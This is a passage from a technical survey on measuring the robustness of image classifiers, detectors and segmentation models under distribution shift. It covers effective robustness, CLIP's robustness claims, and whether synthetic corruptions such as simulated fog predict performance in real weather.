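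This is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 90% means 9 to 1. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and on this scale the results of standard models often lie close to a straight line. The evaluator fits that line by linear regression and converts its predictions back to accuracies. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the result as

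predicted shifted accuracy β(x) = expit(w × logit(x) + b)

where x is the clean accuracy, w and b are the slope and intercept of the line, and expit is the inverse of the logit. Then

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

A standard model on the line scores zero, and a positive score means better shifted accuracy than expected.

Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.6. The shift then multiplies every model's odds of being right by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55. The 80% model's odds fall from 4 to 2.20, which lowers its accuracy to 68.7%. The 90% model's odds fall from 9 to 4.94, which lowers its accuracy to 83.2%.

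| | 80% model | 90% model |
|---|---|---|
| Actual shifted accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Predicted shifted accuracy | 68.7% | 83.2% |
| Effective robustness | +6.3 points | −7.2 points |

The 80% model does better than expected and the 90% model does worse. Their exact scores depend on the line, which is made up for this example. With an intercept of −0.2, the 80% model would score −1.6. The ranking depends much less on the line. The models' shifted accuracies differ by only one point, so the 80% model ranks higher under any line that predicts a rise of more than one point between clean accuracies of 80% and 90%.

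Models on the same line can have very different gaps. The next table shows what the invented line predicts for five standard models. All five have an effective robustness of zero.

| Clean accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Gap | Retention | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.1% | 7.9 points | 60.3% | 1.10 |
| 50% | 35.4% | 14.6 points | 70.9% | 1.29 |
| 80% | 68.7% | 11.3 points | 85.9% | 1.56 |
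| 90% | 83.2% | 6.8 points | 92.4% | 1.68 |
| 99% | 98.2% | 0.8 points | 99.2% | 1.81 |

As clean accuracy rises, the gap grows and then shrinks, retention steadily improves, and the error ratio steadily worsens. A developer who trained a more accurate classifier could therefore report a gain or a loss in robustness, depending on which measure they used.

The same arithmetic applies to Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C results. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the gap hardly changed, while retention rose from 37% to 51%. On the odds scale, corruption cut AlexNet's odds of a correct answer to 20.6% of their clean value and ResNet-50's to 20.1%. A line with a slope of about 1 passes through both points, so neither network looks more robust. A line always fits two points, though, so this doesn't show that other networks follow it.

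Effective robustness is easy to confuse with the plain gap. Yang and colleagues call what seems to be the same comparison the "robustness gap" in the main text and "effective robustness" in an appendix. They say that lower values are better, but higher values are better for the measure defined above.

### Relative robustness, and why one score is not enough

Effective robustness can rise while a model gets worse. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with relative robustness, which compares a modified model with the model it came from:

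relative robustness = shifted accuracy of the modified model − shifted accuracy of the original model

(This is not retention, which some papers call by the same name.)

The ResNet-18 versions show how to use the two scores together if we assume that the line has a slope of 1, as the AlexNet and ResNet-50 results suggest, and passes through the ordinarily trained ResNet-18.

| Version of ResNet-18 | Predicted accuracy on ImageNet-C | Actual accuracy | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
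|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 norm | 31.1% | 36.8% | +5.7 | +3.9 |
| SVCCA | 33.3% | 33.2% | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Only 5% of pathways kept | 23.9% | 28.2% | +4.3 | −4.7 |

The 5% version has almost as much effective robustness as the l1 version, but its relative robustness of −4.7 means it is less accurate on corrupted images than the original model, so it isn't worth using. The SVCCA version gains a little accuracy on corrupted images, but no more than its higher clean accuracy predicts. Only the l1 version has clearly positive scores on both measures, which is what Taori and colleagues require of a useful robustness method.

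Bansal and Grover report a more extreme case. Their classifiers trained only on generated images scored about 30% on ImageNet, yet their effective robustness (actual minus predicted accuracy) averaged 35.6 points over four naturally shifted datasets. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in varied scenes, it was 49.9 points. The predicted accuracy on ObjectNet was therefore below zero unless the classifiers got at least 49.9% of it right, which is very unlikely because Bansal and Grover describe their accuracy on the shifted datasets as poor too.

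The likely cause is extrapolation. Bansal and Grover say they fitted a linear function to standard classifiers, whose clean accuracy is much higher than 30%. A straight line on the ordinary accuracy scale can predict accuracy below zero when extended that far, while a line on the logit scale can't. Even on the logit scale, a prediction far outside the range of the fitted models is mostly guesswork.

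The results for their classifiers trained on both real and generated images are easier to interpret because clean accuracy stayed about the same as under ordinary training. Accuracy rose by about 15 points on ImageNet-Sketch (drawings of ImageNet's objects) and ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions), and effective robustness was 14.9 and 16.7 points, respectively. When a method leaves clean accuracy unchanged, the accuracy predicted from it doesn't change either, so effective and relative robustness are nearly equal.

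Relative robustness compares a modified model with the original. It is useful to a researcher who has modified a ResNet-50, but it has no obvious meaning for someone choosing between two unrelated models.

### What 204 classifiers showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 natural and synthetic conditions. They describe 78 of the models as standard, 86 as having a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, and 30 as trained on substantially more data. (These counts add up to 194, not 204.) They generally fitted the line to the standard models alone.

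Their main analysis covers seven natural shifts of three kinds:

- dataset shifts, in which new images show compatible categories: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and single frames from two video collections;
- consistency shifts, in which a model's score depends on the worst prediction among the frames around each of those video frames;
- an adversarially filtered shift: ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

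Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on the dataset shifts very well. The r² of the linear fit (the share of the variation between models that the line explains) was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for the two video sets. Changing the architecture mostly moved a model along the line, not above it.

The gap remains even when r² is 1.00. All the standard models scored lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, and the line only describes how much lower. Part of the drop reflects harder images, as discussed under "Which clean result should the shifted result be compared with?". An advantage of effective robustness is that difficulty affecting all models alike doesn't lower any one model's result, because it lowers the whole line. For the same reason, effective robustness can't measure the total loss of accuracy under the shift.

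Few models were above the line on the dataset shifts. Among classifiers more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on far more data. Taori and colleagues report an effective robustness of 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories, 1.5 for several networks trained on a billion Instagram images, and 1.1 for EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which used 300 million images from a Google dataset. More data did not reliably help, since a ResNet-101 trained on the same Google dataset scored −0.23.

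EfficientNet-L2's accuracy dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted from its clean accuracy. Even for this model, clean accuracy predicted most of the gap. The 1.1-point difference is also only slightly larger than the roughly one point that could arise by chance on 10,000 images.

Taori and colleagues tested whether the amount of data matters by training some models on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet's images, and others on 125, 250 or 500 of its categories. Accuracy fell with less data, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. This suggests that more images of the same kind only move a model along the line. The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from more varied data, or from datasets much larger than ImageNet.

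On the consistency shifts, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. But the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7. Reporting only the 6.7 would be misleading, because although their predictions varied less from frame to frame than expected for such inaccurate models, an ordinary ResNet-50 still did better on the worst frames.

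ImageNet-R produced much larger effects. One adversarially trained network with a feature-denoising design reached an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Another network, trained with a method called AdvProp, had an effective robustness of only 7.5 but the highest accuracy of any model without extra training data, at 57.8%. Anyone who needs a classifier for such images should prefer the AdvProp model. The conclusion that robustness methods rarely help on natural shifts therefore holds for most of the datasets in this study, but not for all natural shifts. (Whether robustness to synthetic corruption carries over to natural shifts is the subject of the next section.)

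### When the line fails or moves

Miller and colleagues (2021) confirmed the linear pattern over a broader range of shifts and called it "accuracy on the line". According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the exceptions, the pattern can fail for some image corruptions and some shifts in real applications. Miller and colleagues also found cases where models with better clean accuracy did worse on shifted data, as did Teney and colleagues (2022).

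These exceptions change what effective robustness measures. If clean accuracy doesn't predict shifted accuracy, the line is flat, so every model has the same expected shifted accuracy and effective robustness ranks models exactly as shifted accuracy does. If the relation is inverse, expected shifted accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises. Of two models with equal shifted accuracy, the one with higher clean accuracy would then score as more robust despite its larger gap.

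The relation between ImageNet accuracy and ImageNet-A accuracy bends at the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50. Models below that level scored close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A, while above it each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit a separate line to each side. The bend arises because Hendrycks and colleagues built the dataset from images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so it is little evidence of how models respond to unfamiliar photographs in general.

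Even a line that fits well depends on which models the evaluator includes. Among the detectors that Michaelis and colleagues tested on corrupted COCO images, a better backbone raised clean and corrupted average precision (AP) about equally, whereas a better head, as in Cascade Mask R-CNN, raised corrupted AP only about half as much as clean AP.

A line through the backbone results predicts a corrupted AP of about 23.3 for Cascade Mask R-CNN. Its actual score was 20.7, so its effective robustness relative to that line is −2.6 points. But a line through the detectors with different heads passes close to its actual score, which makes its effective robustness about zero. Both lines are valid, the first for testing whether a better head handles corruption as well as a better backbone would, and the second for comparing heads.

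Taori and colleagues acknowledge that expected accuracy may depend on architecture and other properties as well as clean accuracy. An evaluator should at least name the fitted models, show how well the line fits and avoid scoring models whose clean accuracy is far outside the fitted range. Shi and colleagues suggest using their version of the measure only when the fit passes a quality threshold. They also mention a test by Baek and colleagues (2022) that checks for a line without labelled data, based on how often pairs of models agree on clean and shifted images.

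### CLIP and the 75% claim

Nearly all the models above trained on ImageNet at some point, so ImageNet was a natural clean baseline for them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet to identify which caption belongs to which image. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP does not train on ImageNet's labelled photographs first.

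Radford and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP models reduced the "robustness gap" by up to 75%. They define this gap as the difference between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on seven datasets with natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and two video sets. They computed ImageNet accuracy on the categories that match each dataset and averaged the results. For each video set, they averaged the single-frame and worst-frame scores.

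The 75% is the maximum over CLIP models and an average over datasets, so a buyer shouldn't expect it from any particular model in any particular condition. It also depends on which datasets were chosen. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so similar networks probably have an especially large gap there for CLIP to close. Two more of the seven datasets consist of sketches and other renditions, and CLIP may have been trained on many such pictures from the internet.

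Part of CLIP's measured robustness came from the list of categories it could choose from. One of the video datasets has a category "person", which ImageNet lacks, so evaluations usually accept ImageNet's categories for a baseball player, a bridegroom and a scuba diver instead. When Radford and colleagues gave CLIP each dataset's own category names, its average effective robustness rose by 5 points, mostly because of large gains on a few datasets. Being able to switch category names without retraining is useful in practice, but the resulting gain does not come from recognizing images better in unfamiliar conditions.

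Next, they adapted CLIP to ImageNet by training a simple classifier (logistic regression) on top of CLIP's image features, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. The individual changes were:

| Dataset | Change in accuracy after adaptation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 points |
| ImageNetV2 | clear increase |
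| ImageNet-R | −4.7 points |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.8 points |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 points |
| Two video sets | no significant change |

The average gap, measured from the full ImageNet test set, grew by more than 9 points, almost entirely because clean accuracy improved. Average shifted accuracy hardly changed, so it would be odd to call this a collapse in robustness. Effective robustness still fell sharply, because expected shifted accuracy rises with clean accuracy. On the invented line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.6, a rise in clean accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% raises expected shifted accuracy from 63.7% to 76.2%. A model whose shifted accuracy stayed the same would therefore lose 12.5 points of effective robustness.

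Models with equal clean accuracy can be compared without fitting a line. CLIP with a classifier trained on 16 labelled images per category matches zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but is less robust under shift. Training on ImageNet therefore seems to favour features that work mainly on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues could not say whether those features were spurious, or whether training the whole network would have the same effect.

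*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) examined that last case by comparing zero-shot CLIP models with versions fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet and with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Fine-tuning reduced both retention and effective robustness, but the fine-tuned models kept a significant advantage over ordinary classifiers for almost all the pretraining datasets. Ordinary classifiers typically kept less than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted datasets.

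Crabbé and colleagues also tested CLIP models trained only on ImageNet photographs with their original captions, and these models had no effective robustness. CLIP's advantage therefore seems to come from the variety of its training images, not from learning with captions.

### Several clean baselines

If CLIP's advantage comes from its training images, ImageNet may be the wrong clean baseline for it. Suppose one model is trained on ImageNet and another on captioned web images, and an evaluator holds out a test set from each source.

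| Test images | ImageNet-trained model | Web-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80% | 50% |
| Web images | 50% | 80% |
| Shifted images | 60% | 60% |

With ImageNet as the baseline, the ImageNet-trained model loses 20 points and the web-trained model gains 10. With web images as the baseline, the ImageNet-trained model gains and the web-trained model loses. Each model looks robust when the baseline is data it did not train on, because its "clean" score is then too low.

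Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. Over most of the range, the YFCC models scored higher on ImageNetV2 than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. But when the models were matched by accuracy on held-out YFCC images instead, the ImageNet models mostly scored higher on ImageNetV2.

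Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both clean scores at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b)

where x and y are the accuracies on the two clean sets. Effective robustness is again the actual shifted accuracy minus the prediction. In the invented example, weights of 0.5 and an intercept of −0.29 predict 60% for both models, so both have an effective robustness of zero.

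To fit the formula, Shi and colleagues trained models on ImageNet, on YFCC and on mixtures of the two. They then repeated the comparison with LAION, another collection of captioned images, in place of YFCC. Neither YFCC nor LAION has category labels, so they labeled test images automatically by matching captions to ImageNet's category names. The table shows average effective robustness across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

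| Comparison | Models | ImageNet as the only baseline | Both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | Trained on ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | Trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | Trained on ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | Trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

With both baselines, the average advantage of the LAION models disappears and the predictions become far more accurate. On ImageNet-R, the average error of the LAION comparison falls from 9.23 points to 1.32, and r² rises from 0.216 to 0.982.

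The single-baseline column also shows how the choice of fitted models affects the score. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers score −5.05 there because Shi and colleagues fitted one line to all the models together, and the LAION models raised the line. If the line had been fitted to the ImageNet classifiers alone, they would score about zero.

Adding a second predictor never worsens a regression's fit to its own data, so the better fit alone would prove little. A stronger test applies the formula to models that were not used to fit it. In this test, average effective robustness for LAION models from OpenCLIP, a public collection, fell from 22.59 points with ImageNet alone as the baseline to 1.30 with both baselines. More remained on ImageNet-R, where it fell from 39.80 points to 7.49.

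A reasonable objection to this procedure is that, if LAION contains many drawings, accuracy on held-out LAION images partly measures how well a model recognises drawings. Using that accuracy to predict accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch would then factor out the ability that makes LAION models useful there. Shi and colleagues assume that the clean sets are closer to each other than to the shifted sets, and they admit it is unclear whether the usual "shifted" sets are still shifted for models trained on such broad data.

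Bansal and Grover's results support this worry. They generated their training images partly from prompts for sketches and other renditions. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, the generated images were closer to ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R than real ImageNet photographs were. Gains were about 15 points on those two datasets, compared with about one point on ObjectNet and none on ImageNetV2. The classifiers seem to have improved because their training data now covered sketches and renditions, rather than because they had learned to cope with unfamiliar conditions.

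The two baselines therefore suit different purposes. A company that wants to recognise objects in drawings can use the accuracy on drawings directly, whether that accuracy comes from broad training or a more general ability. A company that can't list in advance the conditions its model will face needs evidence of the general ability, and an effective robustness near zero with both baselines suggests that training on captioned web images did not provide it. Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge the result of Shi and colleagues but keep ImageNet as their baseline, which is fair for a study of shifts away from ImageNet.

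The correction also requires knowing every model's training data. OpenAI never released the 400 million images used to train the original CLIP, so nobody outside the company can build a matching clean test set, and the result for YFCC and LAION models is only indirect evidence about the 75% claim. Some methods complicate the correction even when the data are public. WiSE-FT, for example, averages the weights of a CLIP model before and after fine-tuning. With both baselines, WiSE-FT models that started from LAION models still had an average effective robustness of 4.68 points. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because the training distribution of an averaged model is unclear.

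Checking for copied test images does not solve the problem, because a model may have trained on thousands of similar scenes even if its training data contained none of the test images. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for near-duplicates of images from 35 test datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. They found no overlap with ObjectNet, whose images are newer than CLIP's training data. When a model's training data is undisclosed, an evaluator can report accuracy in each condition and the gap from a named clean set, but has no sound way to tell how much familiarity with the "shifted" images has narrowed that gap.

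## Do synthetic corruptions predict performance in real conditions?

If a detector loses little accuracy in simulated fog, its developers would like to conclude that it will lose little in real fog. Simulation is useful because test sets of real bad weather are often small, whereas a program can add fog to every labelled clear image the developers have. Foggy Driving, for instance, has only 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). With so few images, chance could move an accuracy of 75% by about 8 points in either direction.

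Synthetic corruptions predict real performance in a strong sense if the robustness gap is about as large under, for example, rendered fog as in real fog. They predict it in a weaker sense if models that do better under synthetic corruptions also do better in real conditions, or if a training method that helps in one setting also helps in the other. Most of the evidence concerns the weaker senses.

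### Image classifiers on new photographs

Taori and colleagues tested whether classifiers that resist synthetic corruption also resist natural shifts. For models with robustness training or extra data, they measured effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts. Effective robustness under image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05. They reached similar conclusions for the other natural shifts they studied.

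The average over corruptions could hide a few useful ones, so the study also examined each synthetic test separately. None predicted all the natural shifts consistently. Brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated better than most with performance on new datasets, but models trained on these two corruptions showed no substantial effective robustness on those datasets.

This is good evidence that resistance to noise and blur does little to help a classifier on new, ordinary photographs. It is much weaker evidence about snow, because none of these natural shifts was chosen for its weather. The correlation with ImageNetV2 was also unlikely to be high, because little real variation was left to predict. Few accurate models were more than a point or two from the line on that dataset, and sampling error alone is about one point.

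Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) supplied a counterexample at about the same time. They introduced ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and DeepAugment, which trains models on synthetically transformed images. Taori and colleagues themselves measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R for DeepAugment combined with AugMix, a similar method. Some models with extra training data did better, reaching up to 29.1 points. Synthetic training can therefore help with a natural shift, plausibly because renditions mainly change an object's texture and colours, which synthetic transformations also change.

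### Detectors in rain, snow and darkness

Michaelis and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images from the driving dataset BDD100K and tested it on clear, rainy and snowy images. In a separate experiment, they trained it on daytime images and tested it on nighttime ones. As in their corruption tests, they compared training on ordinary images, stylized images and both together. They measured performance by average precision (AP).

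| Training images | Clear | Rain | Snow | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.8 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 21.5 |
| Stylized | 20.9 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 24.0 | 16.8 |
| Both | 27.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.0 | 22.5 |

Training on both kinds of image, which had improved results on synthetic corruptions, also improved them by 0.4 points in rain, 0.6 in snow and 1.0 at night. The gain on corrupted Cityscapes images was larger, at 5.0 points, but the detector had also lost more on those images. Training on both recovered 14% of the loss in snow and 12% at night, compared with 12% on corrupted COCO images and 21% on corrupted Cityscapes. By this measure, the benefit carried over fairly well. The rain result is weak evidence either way, since the detector lost only 0.2 points there. Michaelis and colleagues point out that many "rainy" images show only wet roads.

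However, the detector trained only on stylized images beat the ordinary detector on corrupted Cityscapes images, by 14.7 to 12.2, but was nearly five points worse in real snow and at night. Choosing between the two by their corrupted scores would have meant picking the one that did worse in those real conditions. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different training data, but the favourable comparison above is imperfect too.

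Michaelis and colleagues also count Foggy Cityscapes as a test of real-world distortion. Training on both kinds of image raised AP in its densest fog from 18.7 to 26.2, by far the largest gain in these tests. But the fog is simulated, if carefully, so this gain cannot count as evidence that synthetic results carry over to real weather.

### Simulated against recorded weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) makes a more direct comparison. It scores segmentation models trained on Cityscapes on two tests. The simulated test applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at severity 3, to Cityscapes images. The recorded test uses ACDC's images of real fog, night, rain and snow. The table shows how well the models' scores (mIoU) on the two tests correlate.

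| Simulated condition | Recorded condition | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions, and that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. The last two rows hardly support this. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The night result is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images brighter.

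Chance could explain some of the differences between rows. The benchmark lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes. If these were independent observations, the 95% interval would be about 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related.

These correlations also compare scores, not gaps. The difference matters, as three invented models show.

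| Model | Clean score | Simulated fog | Real fog | Simulated gap | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 48 | 32 | 12 | 28 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| C | 80 | 72 | 48 | 8 | 32 |

In this example, the scores in simulated and real fog correlate perfectly, because C is the best model in every condition and A the worst. The gaps have a correlation of −1, so the model with the smallest gap in simulated fog has the largest in real fog. Simulation also understates every model's gap by more than half.

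Good models tend to score well in all conditions, which by itself raises the correlations between scores. The high correlation for snow is therefore only moderate evidence that the simulation reproduces the effect of snow. The low correlation for fog is stronger evidence that the simulation does not reproduce the effect of fog, although it could also arise if the models all had similar scores in fog.

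### Why simulated fog may fail

The ImageNet-C program treats a photograph as a flat picture and does not know how far away anything is. Real fog hides a distant car much more than a near one. Foggy Cityscapes accounts for this with the Koschmieder model, which gives each pixel the value

foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × colour of the fog, with t = e^(−β × distance)

Here t is the share of an object's light that reaches the camera, and β sets the density of the fog. Foggy Cityscapes uses β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre, which give t values of 61%, 37% and 14% for a car 100 metres away.

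Using depth makes simulated fog more realistic, but the predicted loss still depends on the fog's density. Michaelis and colleagues' ordinary detector lost 6.2, 11.3 and 17.7 AP points at the three densities, so even a perfect simulation would predict the real loss only if the density of the real fog were known. The fog model also uses a uniform density across the scene, while real fog is often uneven. Agnihotri and colleagues leave corruptions that use depth to future work, so their weak result for fog does not show that better rendering would also fail.

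ACDC could be used to test directly how well synthetic fog predicts performance in real fog. An evaluator could render fog onto its labelled images of normal conditions and compare the resulting drop in performance with the drop in real fog at the same places. Agnihotri and colleagues tested synthetic corruptions on Cityscapes images instead, so their comparison mixes the effects of weather with those of location and camera.

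*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that mixing fog densities in the training data gave comparable results with 25% less data when the test fog was also synthetic. On real fog, detectors trained only on synthetic fog did not convincingly beat detectors trained on clear images. The paper suggests that errors in estimated depth and other flaws in the simulation may explain this. The experiment tested whether synthetic fog is useful for training detectors, not whether it can rank them. But if detectors can learn features of rendered fog that real fog lacks, a good score on rendered fog may partly reflect those features.

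All of this evidence comes from cameras. *FogDrive* (2026) simulates fog at three densities for both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It deliberately leaves its radar data unchanged, so a detector that used only radar would show no drop in performance in the simulated fog, even if real fog degrades radar. *FogDrive* advises validating any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

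### How far the disagreement is real

The studies measured different things, which accounts for much of their disagreement.

| | Natural condition | Models | What the study compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | New photographs (ImageNetV2) | Many classifiers | Accuracy beyond that expected from clean accuracy | Correlation of 0.24 |
| Michaelis and colleagues | Rain, snow and night | One detector, trained in three ways | AP before and after a change in training | Small gains in all three conditions from training on both kinds of image |
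| Agnihotri and colleagues | Fog, night, rain and snow | Segmentation models of many designs | mIoU under simulation and in recorded weather | Correlation of 0.759 |

The most important difference is probably that Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean accuracy before calculating their correlation, and Agnihotri and colleagues did not. Raw accuracy on corrupted images would probably also have predicted raw accuracy on ImageNetV2 quite well, since better classifiers generally do better on both. Agnihotri and colleagues' correlation of 0.759 would probably fall if each model's clean score were taken into account.

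The type of shift matters too. Synthetic snow at least resembles real snow, whereas no corruption in ImageNet-C resembles the difference between two sets of ordinary photographs. Detection and segmentation depend more on small and distant objects than classification does, but the effect of the task is harder to judge because these studies changed the task, the shift and the measure all at once.

### Training on something close to the test

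A model can also do well on a corruption suite because it was trained on similar corruptions. Developers often train on altered copies of their images, a practice known as data augmentation. Mintun and colleagues (2021) examined augmentations meant to improve robustness in general and, according to *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), found that these worked well only because they resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

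If so, a smaller gap on ImageNet-C does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in conditions that neither the augmentations nor the test resemble. Banning the 15 test corruptions from training does not prevent this, because a differently named augmentation can still produce similar images. Whether the resemblance is a fault depends on the use. A company that expects grainy night images should train on grain, and a test with similar grain would then be a fair check of that one condition.

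### Counting one weakness several times

Corruptions can also resemble each other. Laugros and colleagues measure this by checking whether training on one corruption helps with another. Their overlapping score for corruptions c₁ and c₂ requires three copies of the same network: m₀ trains on ordinary images, m₁ on images that include c₁, and m₂ on images that include c₂. If R(m, c) is the retention of model m under corruption c, then

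overlap = max{0, ½ × [(R(m₁, c₂) − R(m₀, c₂)) / (R(m₂, c₂) − R(m₀, c₂)) + (R(m₂, c₁) − R(m₀, c₁)) / (R(m₁, c₁) − R(m₀, c₁))]}

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption as a share of the benefit of training on the right one. Suppose that c₁ is noise and c₂ is blur, and that the three copies have these retentions:

| Trained on | Under noise | Under blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 40% | 50% |
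| Noise | 90% | 60% |
| Blur | 55% | 90% |

Training on noise gains 10 of the 40 available points under blur, or 0.25. Training on blur gains 15 of the 50 available points under noise, or 0.30. The overlap score is the average of these two fractions, 0.275. A score of 1 would mean that the two corruptions are interchangeable for training, and a score of 0 would mean that training on one doesn't help with the other.

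Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 ImageNet categories. Two architectures gave very similar results. The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly, as did the broader set of corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression). They then split the corruptions into the eight with the most overlap (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven, and compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four versions trained for robustness.

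They also looked for corruptions that did not overlap with any of the 15, and found two. "Border" covers the edges of the image with a uniform shade, and "obstruction" covers a square somewhere in the image. The scores below are corruption errors, which measure a model's mistakes relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better.

| Training | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
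|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Ordinary and stylized images | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT (training on adversarial noise) | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods helped more with the overlapping group. ANT improved that group by 21 points and the other by only 5. Laugros and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers guiding their work with an unbalanced benchmark. This may be part of the reason, but ANT trains on noise, so it should help most with noise under any benchmark. The ordinary network also had slightly more room for improvement on the overlapping group.

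The last two columns are more worrying. DeepAugment had the best results on both ImageNet-C groups but the worst on border and obstruction, where it did clearly worse than ordinary training. Obstruction is not unusual in driving, since mud on a lens or a parked van can hide part of a scene. DeepAugment's advantage on ImageNet-C did carry over to ImageNet-R, where it contributed to the gain.

### CLIP's mixed results

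Models trained on images from the web show a different pattern. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared zero-shot CLIP models with ImageNet classifiers of matching design on ImageNet-C and on the seven natural shifts used by Taori and colleagues and Radford and colleagues. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. The averages over natural shifts, the gaps and the retentions below are calculated from the paper's published accuracies.

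| Model | Clean | Natural shifts | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C gap | ImageNet-C retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 37.0 | 51.5% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9% | 47.5% | 26.7% | 33.2 | 44.6% |
| ResNet-101, ordinary | 77.4% | 39.8% | 44.1% | 33.3 | 57.0% |
| ResNet-101, CLIP | 62.3% | 53.1% | 32.1% | 30.3 | 51.5% |
| ViT-B/32, ordinary | 78.7% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 27.9 | 64.5% |
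| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 63.4% | 53.9% | 40.3% | 23.1 | 63.6% |
| ViT-B/16, ordinary | 84.2% | 58.8% | 60.1% | 24.1 | 71.4% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 68.4% | 62.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 | 64.1% |

CLIP was more accurate on average under the natural shifts and less accurate on ImageNet-C in all four pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is not robust to synthetic shifts. Accuracy and retention support this conclusion, but the gap is smaller for CLIP in three of the four pairs. The fourth is too close to call because another table in the paper lists a clean accuracy of 66.9% for CLIP's ViT-B/16, which would make its gap 23.1 points. CLIP is about 15 points less accurate than its counterparts on clean images, which accounts for much of its low accuracy on corrupted ones. Wang and colleagues also describe CLIP's effective robustness on their synthetic and adversarial tests as comparable.

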